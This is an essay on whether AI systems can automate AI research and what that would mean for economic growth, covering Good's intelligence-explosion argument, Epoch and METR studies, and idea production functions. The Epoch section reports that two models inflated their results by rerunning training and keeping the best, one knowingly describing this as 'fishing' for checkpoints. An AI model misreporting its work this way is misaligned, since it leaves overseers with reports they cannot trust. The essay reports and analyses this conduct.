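If a wage or a prize can motivate research as well as curiosity can, a machine without curiosity might also do research, including on how to build better machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good based a famous argument on this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make. Most writers now call such a machine a superintelligence.

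Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes creativity. "All intellectual activities" covers having new ideas about how to build machines, so he never had to show that a machine could have them. He knew that the computers of his day could not. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he says that machines are better at routine calculation but "man has the advantage in imagination". He thought people would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, to design the first ultraintelligent machine. After that, machines would produce the new ideas, and Good declined to guess what principles they would devise.

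The argument also assumes that there will always be large improvements left to find. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. An explosion requires the gains to stay large from one generation to the next, even though designers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

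Today's models don't meet Good's definition, but they already help build their successors. It is therefore important to know how far this process can go if machines do most of the engineering but people still supply most of the new concepts.

### Engineering, search and new concepts

Much of the work that improves a language model is engineering, such as fixing bugs or making code run faster on the same chips. Some is search, in which a team tries many settings and keeps those that score best. Occasionally an improvement needs a new concept. Until 2017, the leading language models mostly read text one word at a time and kept a running summary. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's models, dropped the summary and let each word draw directly on the others. Better tuning would have improved the older networks without turning them into transformers. But the concept was partly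 a recombination, since researchers had already added the same mechanism to the older networks.

Search can achieve a lot without a new concept. Prime Intellect had AI agents compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

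### Inventing a training method

In October, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Each model had to develop a new technique for the training that follows pretraining and beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

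On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which makes a useless method look good. If a method does nothing and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model).

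Knowing about SDPO helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised details of SDPO, got the best score by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble implementing good ideas as well as thinking of them.

SDPO sets a high standard. Epoch chose it knowing that it worked, and most human researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time probably wouldn't match it either. These models fell well short of good recent work on one problem, but that doesn't show they can't have a useful new idea.

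### Two unpublished questions

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One was how to control a language model's personality traits, and the other was how a model that works with tables can detect that new data no longer resemble the old. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

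The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, 12 of the researchers involved had estimated the chance of an acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem themselves.

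Each paper scored highest, or joint highest, on originality, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. The agents went wrong in deciding what to do next. They began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data and dropped it when the test failed. If a small test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, a researcher who relies on it will abandon seven out of ten good ideas. Both agents ended up with negative results that their experiments were too weak to support. The agent working on personality traits had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

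The agents could also ask a second AI model to review their drafts. The reviewing model never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck in their first conclusions. The researchers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers is a very small sample. But a second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

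*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes an earlier success, in which a system called The AI Scientist wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the system's developers had entered three papers. If each paper had a 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time.

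Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. The best, Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a system meant to choose its own improvements.

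### Faster progress at Anthropic

These results seem hard to reconcile with what METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found at Anthropic. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

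Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

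The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), which is that Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because agents were not good enough at the time. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose by a similar amount in late 2025. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks that AI is now the main reason for the faster pace. Its reasons are redacted, so the public evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the public evidence that AI caused it.

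Even if METR is right about the cause, its estimate is compatible with the other tests. Suppose a team has 100 ideas for improving a model and needs a month to build and test each one. If agents cut that to three days, the team gets through the list ten times as fast without having better ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do this kind of work. METR's figure also concerns well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether a model has improved, while the other tests mostly required models to choose a direction and recognise when it had failed.

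### The limit set by the remaining work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on coding, experiments and writing, and 20 on choosing what to try. If AI makes the 80 days' work instant, the project still takes 20 days, so research goes at most five times as fast. If AI makes that work ten times faster instead, the project takes 28 days and the speed-up is 3.6. In general, if a share a of the work becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

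1 / (1 − a + a/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The speed-up never exceeds 1 / (1 − a), however large s becomes. In practice the limit is lower, because some experiments take weeks of computing no matter how quickly an agent writes the code.

Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to code. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project still needs the same amount of other work, instant coding can at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Either the other work has limited them less than that, or much of the new code is longer or less useful than the old.

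Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks that researchers' own work has sped up far more than the models' progress. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from both computing power and better methods. Suppose computing power used to supply 40 of every 100 units of progress and better methods the other 60. To double progress to 200 units with no extra growth in computing power, better methods would have to supply 160 units, about 2.7 times as much as before.

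Finding better methods also takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of their product. Increasing output 2.7 times with the same computing power then takes about seven times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and raises the estimate to roughly ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

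If choosing what to try still takes people 20% of the original time, the work can speed up at most fivefold. A tenfold speed-up requires that no more than 10% of the old work still goes at the old speed. So if Cotra is right, AI has already taken over some of the choosing or made people much faster at it. But the estimate depends heavily on how much progress has accelerated. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives a labour speed-up of only about 2.8, well below the fivefold limit. Cotra's model also sets no limit on what extra labour can do with a fixed number of chips, though a laboratory whose chips are all busy can't test anything more.

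The limit applies to Good's argument too. If new concepts arrive at a human pace, faster engineering will use up the possibilities of each one sooner. Progress may then come in bursts with waits between them, as in Mokyr's account of fifteenth-century invention.

### Whether cheap attempts can replace good choices

A machine that is bad at choosing ideas may still succeed if it can test enough of them. If each test takes 100 hours of chip time, 3,000 hours are enough for 30 tests. If a good researcher's ideas work one time in ten, the chance that at least one of the 30 succeeds is 96%. If a model's ideas work one time in a hundred, the chance is 26%, and the model needs about ten times as many tests to match the researcher. That is feasible when each test is small. But if each test takes 1,000 hours, there is time for only three, and the chances fall to 27% for the researcher and 3% for the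 model.

Researchers often test ideas on small models first for this reason, but an improvement to a small model doesn't always carry over to a large one. More attempts also produce more false successes, as Fable 5's reruns showed, and someone has to weed these out. One commenter on Kwa's analysis says their team can test more ideas for new products than before, but finds good ones about as often.

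Trying many ideas is more practical in AI research than in most other sciences. A biologist may wait months for an experiment, whereas an AI researcher can often train a small model and measure the result within days. In much of the everyday work of improving models, researchers can therefore test many ideas instead of choosing the right one in advance. This is less likely to work for a concept like the transformer if its advantage shows up only in large models or after other changes.

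### Whether the human share will keep shrinking

The fivefold limit assumes that people's share stays at 20%, but that share could change. If it falls to 5%, the limit rises to 20, and at 1% it rises to 100. Automating the last few per cent therefore raises the limit far more than automating the first few. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation from Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

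However, a share of decisions doesn't measure time spent or importance. A research director might make one decision in a hundred, but that decision might determine whether the other 99 were worth making. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published on November 30 describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects. But people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

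Developers may also be able to train models to choose better. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI reviewer could reliably judge research, developers could use its verdicts to improve an AI researcher through reinforcement learning. Their own reviewer rejected every paper, and all of them deserved it, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one. Training should be easiest for choices whose results are clear within days, such as which small experiment to run next, and will be much harder for choices whose value takes years to become clear. The human share will therefore probably keep shrinking, but people who extrapolate from the easier choices may underestimate how long the last few per cent will take to automate.

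### Danger without new concepts

A machine could be dangerous long before it met Good's definition. Finding a flaw in widely used software usually means applying known techniques to code that nobody has checked carefully enough. In Boden's terms this is exploration, which AI already does well, as its mathematical results show. AISI warns that automated research could advance capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons faster than people can measure the risks and develop safeguards. If two years of progress take one year and safety testing goes no faster, testers have half as long to examine each advance.

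Faster research does not by itself make the current models dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

This is the strongest of the three replies because it holds even if machines never have a transformational idea. It also separates two claims that people often confuse. Good's claim that people would not need to invent anything else depends on machines having the imagination he thought they lacked. The claim that AI could soon become hard to control depends much less on that imagination, since people could keep supplying the occasional new concept while machines developed each one faster than anyone could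 check.

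## What creativity has to do with economic growth

Faster research might speed up the wider economy too, even if the machines doing it are not very creative. Economists study such questions with an idea production function, an equation relating the growth of technology to research effort and to what people already know. A common version is

growth rate of A = L / A^b.

Here A is the level of technology, usually total factor productivity, L is research effort, and b measures how much harder improvements become as technology advances. A fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever if b is 0, but growth keeps slowing if b is above 0.

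### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that research effort had risen substantially across many industries and firms while its productivity had fallen sharply. According to Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the American economy is equivalent to b = 3.1. This means that each time technology doubles, research effort must be about 8.6 times (2^3.1) as large to keep growth at the same rate.

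Their best-known example is the computer chip. Doubling the number of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about 21 times over the period they studied, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. That makes b about 0.2 for chips, far lower than for the economy as a whole.

If b is 3 and research effort (L) grows by 3% a year, technology (A) grows by 1% a year in the long run, because A³ has to grow as fast as L. If a country permanently doubles its research effort, technology grows by 2% a year at first, but improvements become harder sooner and growth falls back towards 1%. Technology is about 14% above its former path after 23 years and eventually settles 26% above it, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. A tenfold increase in research effort eventually raises technology about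 115% above its former path.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the estimate in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* because it treats growth in output as growth in ideas. They separated the two by matching American firms' patents to census records from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research typically got about 2.6% more patents, and by the mid-2010s it got about 4.8% more. Firms with more new patents also continued to grow faster. The decline was in the part of firms' growth that their own patents do not explain.

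Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones that nobody patents. But if the researchers are right, a machine that produces many more ideas would not remove whatever is holding growth back.

Another reason for caution is that b comes from research by people. The difficulty may be partly that a scientist now has to learn so much before reaching the frontier. A model that has read most of a field doesn't have that problem, and breadth of knowledge seems to have helped Claude with the Riemann hypothesis. It may also be partly that the easiest discoveries have already been made. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones use a fishing metaphor to separate these causes. AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but it would not change "what is in the pond".

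### When growth would accelerate

AI could make research effort depend on the level of technology, A, because better technology makes it possible to buy more machines, which can do more research. If research effort is proportional to A^k, the growth rate is proportional to A^k / A^b, or A^(k − b), so growth accelerates if k is greater than b and slows down if k is smaller. With b = 3, growth accelerates only if each doubling of technology increases research effort more than eightfold.

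If k is 4 and growth starts at 2% a year, the growth rate doubles every time technology doubles, and the equation has technology reaching infinity after 50 years. No real economy could do that, so the result means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the equation stopped it.

Automating research might not be enough to cause this. If machines do all the research but people still produce all goods and services, doubling technology roughly doubles output, and so doubles the number of machines the economy can afford for research. That makes k equal to 1, well short of 3. If machines also do a share α of production, more output pays for more machines, which produce more output, and k rises to 1 / (1 − α). With α at one third, roughly capital's share of income today, k is 1.5. It exceeds 3 only if α is above two thirds.

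This calculation, which follows a model by Aghion and two co-authors, matters to the dispute about creativity because at b = 3 even a machine with unlimited imagination could not make growth accelerate indefinitely if research were the only work it did. It could still give technology a large boost. The condition for indefinite acceleration would be much easier to meet in a field like chip design, where b is low.

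### Where creativity enters the equation

If AI only speeds up routine steps, the remaining human work might limit research to five times its old speed. If we treat this as a fivefold increase in research effort, technology would eventually be 71% above its former path, since 5^(1/3) is about 1.71. That would be a very large gain, but growth would still return to its old rate.

If AI can do the whole of an ordinary researcher's job, research effort can grow as fast as the supply of computers. If that effort doubled every year, technology would eventually grow by 26% a year for as long as the doubling continued. The AI researchers would have to do everything that research requires, including deciding what to study, but they would not have to do it better than people.

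Choosing better questions could also raise the quality of research. If this only makes each researcher more productive, it has the same effect as hiring more of them. A machine ten times as good at choosing problems would eventually raise technology by 115%. Creativity would have a larger effect on long-run growth if it lowered b, perhaps by opening new fields where easy discoveries remain. With b at 1.5 instead of 3, technology would grow twice as fast for the same growth in research effort.

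Transformational creativity is the most obvious way machines might lower b, but they would have to open new fields more often than people have, or open better ones. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 already allows for the new fields that people opened, because it covers decades that include the transistor and molecular biology.

Almeida and colleagues also modelled several ways AI could enter the equation, including one where it makes past ideas more useful for finding new ones. Their simulations produced explosive growth only with particular, perhaps unlikely, combinations of parameter values. Writing in January 2024, they dismissed human-level AI as science fiction, so their conclusion applies mainly to AI as a research tool.

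### Whether recombination could be enough

In his 1998 paper "Recombinant Growth", the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. Four ideas make six pairs. If every pair produces a new idea, there are then ten ideas, which make 45 pairs. Six of these have already been tried, but if the other 39 also work, there are 49 ideas, which make 1,176 pairs. In practice most pairs are useless, but this only delays the rapid growth in ideas. If one pair in a hundred works, 1,000 ideas still lead to about 5,000 more.

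On this model, combinational creativity alone could sustain growth, because untried combinations multiply much faster than anyone can try them. Growth eventually depends on how quickly people can turn promising combinations into something that works. This resembles the argument for generate-and-test systems, which need a good test more than an inspired guess. It also suggests that language models, which are very good at combining ideas, would mostly add to the already plentiful supply of untried combinations.

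But having more combinations doesn't guarantee better ones. If the value of a combination follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random combinations will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each hundredfold increase in testing brings a smaller improvement than the last. Weitzman's model avoids this problem by letting successful combinations become the ingredients of new ones, so the whole curve can move up. Whether this happens in practice depends on the field. Crossing maize varieties can raise yields, for example, but only up to a limit, because a plant can't store more energy than it receives from the sun.

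The economist Noah Smith suggests on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI might expand the range of possible discoveries as well as change who makes them. He thinks there may be "cloud laws", regularities in nature or society that are too complicated for a person to understand or explain but that a machine could learn and use. His main example is human language, which linguists never reduced to simple rules but language models learned to produce. AlphaFold's predictions seem to fit the description too. If there are many such regularities, people have hardly begun to find them, and the estimate of b from human research would be a poor guide. Nobody knows how many there are, and AlphaFold also had to learn from decades of laboratory measurements.

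### Weak links

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the wide gap between the two groups' growth forecasts mainly to bottlenecks, and how far a shortage of one thing can hold back everything else. For example, a car factory with unlimited free tyres still can't build more cars than it has engines.

Economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI does tasks that account for a share s of the economy with infinite productivity, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

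(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this to half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy, as a stand-in for the tasks people do by thinking. They set σ at 0.3, which raises output by less than 20%. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy where automation produces new ideas, and new ideas produce more automation. They set b to 3. In one version, machines improve at each task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, the rate they estimate for American business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other version, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. If such tasks remain, growth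 eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

These numbers are rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". Still, the simulations show what the curiosity argument would mean for the economy if it were true. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that people must still decide "what hypothesis to test". If machines could never learn to do this well, choosing hypotheses would be a permanent weak link, and even a small one would eventually limit growth.

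But people freed from the other tasks could all work on the one that remained. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would make the economy about 3.6 times as large, even if people still did the other 5%. The world could therefore become much richer even if people always had a role in choosing questions.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. Its author expects the economy to be growing at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice as fast as in Jones's fastest scenario. The objection about tasks has some force, because people often get round a bottleneck by changing the process. Online shops, for example, removed most of the need for the shop assistant's job without automating it. Even so, Aghion and his co-authors note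 that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War without making the economy grow faster.

### Geniuses, workers and organisations

Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) makes the best-known case for a transformation driven by research. He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate producing the compressed century of discoveries that Wolf doubted. He reasons that a few discoveries, often made by the same few people, drive most progress in biology, and that adding many talented, creative researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. Unlike many forecasts of economic growth, his therefore depends on machines being creative.

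The equation gives a rough idea of how much research this would take. If technology normally grows by 1% a year, fitting a century of progress into ten years means growth of 10% a year, so research effort must rise tenfold at once. By the end of the decade, technology is 2.7 times its starting level. If b is 3, A³ is 20 times its starting level, so research effort must be 200 times what it was. Millions of AI researchers could plausibly supply that, though b may be different in biology. Amodei lists other limits, including slow experiments, missing data and laws that hold up clinical trials. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he gives more attention to the dangers but still treats economic growth of 10% to 20% a year as possible.

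Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work, not research. If AI doubled the number of workers and companies doubled their buildings and equipment to match, output would roughly double without new ideas, whereas doubling research effort raises technology by only 26%, and that takes decades. Erdil and Barnett also think that an AI able to do everything a researcher does, including the practical work, could do most other jobs too, so broad automation would probably arrive at about the same time as automated research. They have since helped found a company that aims to automate ordinary work, which gives them a stake in the argument.

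If they are right, machines could transform the economy without being creative in any strong sense. But copying existing work has limits. An economy with twice as many workers and no new technology needs roughly twice as much energy and raw material. It gives people more of the goods they already had, but no cures for diseases that nobody can yet treat.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a third view in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects are felt. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. Most jobs mix the two, so a company can't simply hand them over to a model. It has to decide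 who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

The electric motor is the usual precedent for the adoption of AI. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, quotes the historian Paul David, who called the change to electric factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Companies may adopt AI faster, since they need no new buildings and can ask the AI itself for advice, but they still have to rearrange the work.

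### What the productivity figures show

So far, US productivity growth looks healthy but not extraordinary. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first official estimate, that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%. On December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised that to 4.9%, the highest rate since 2020. But a single quarter means little, because the first estimate for the previous quarter was only 1.4%, according to Newsroom America. Over the whole year, output per hour rose by 2.4%.

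Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. The period began before chatbots and includes the pandemic, so we can't tell from the official averages how much of the improvement is due to AI. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, so it is not a direct measure of technical progress.

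The change is small partly because the models that proved famous conjectures are less than a year old, and public research has typically taken eight to fifteen years to affect productivity. Another reason is that much of what AI has discovered has no price. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to measured output unless someone finds a use for it. And when an employee saves an hour on a report, the company's output rises only if the employee does something else of value with the time.

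Smith discusses a possible deeper reason, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns because many important things, such as election results, are too unpredictable for anyone to forecast much better than skilled people already do. He thinks AI could still raise productivity a great deal, because companies can run as many copies as they can afford and because AI can process far more data than people can. It might, for instance, learn the thousands of small, unwritten tricks that make one factory better than another. This exploration would be slow and unglamorous, but it could be worth more to the economy than a famous proof.

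Most published forecasts of AI's effect on growth over the next decade are modest. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Over ten years, productivity would gain less than 1% by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% by Aghion and Bunel's. Both estimates predate today's agents. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that Jones still expected a modest effect this summer, even though he thinks AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

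Economists have little direct evidence of what AI does to a company's research. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence" in the data or findings of a study that newspapers and leading economists had cited widely, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. In the paper, released in late 2024, an MIT doctoral student reported that more than 1,000 scientists at a large company had received an AI tool for designing materials, in random order, and had gone on to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. The student also reported that the tool had taken over much of the work of generating ideas, leaving scientists to judge its suggestions. These results are not evidence of how AI affects research, but people still cite them in arguments about how much AI speeds up discovery.
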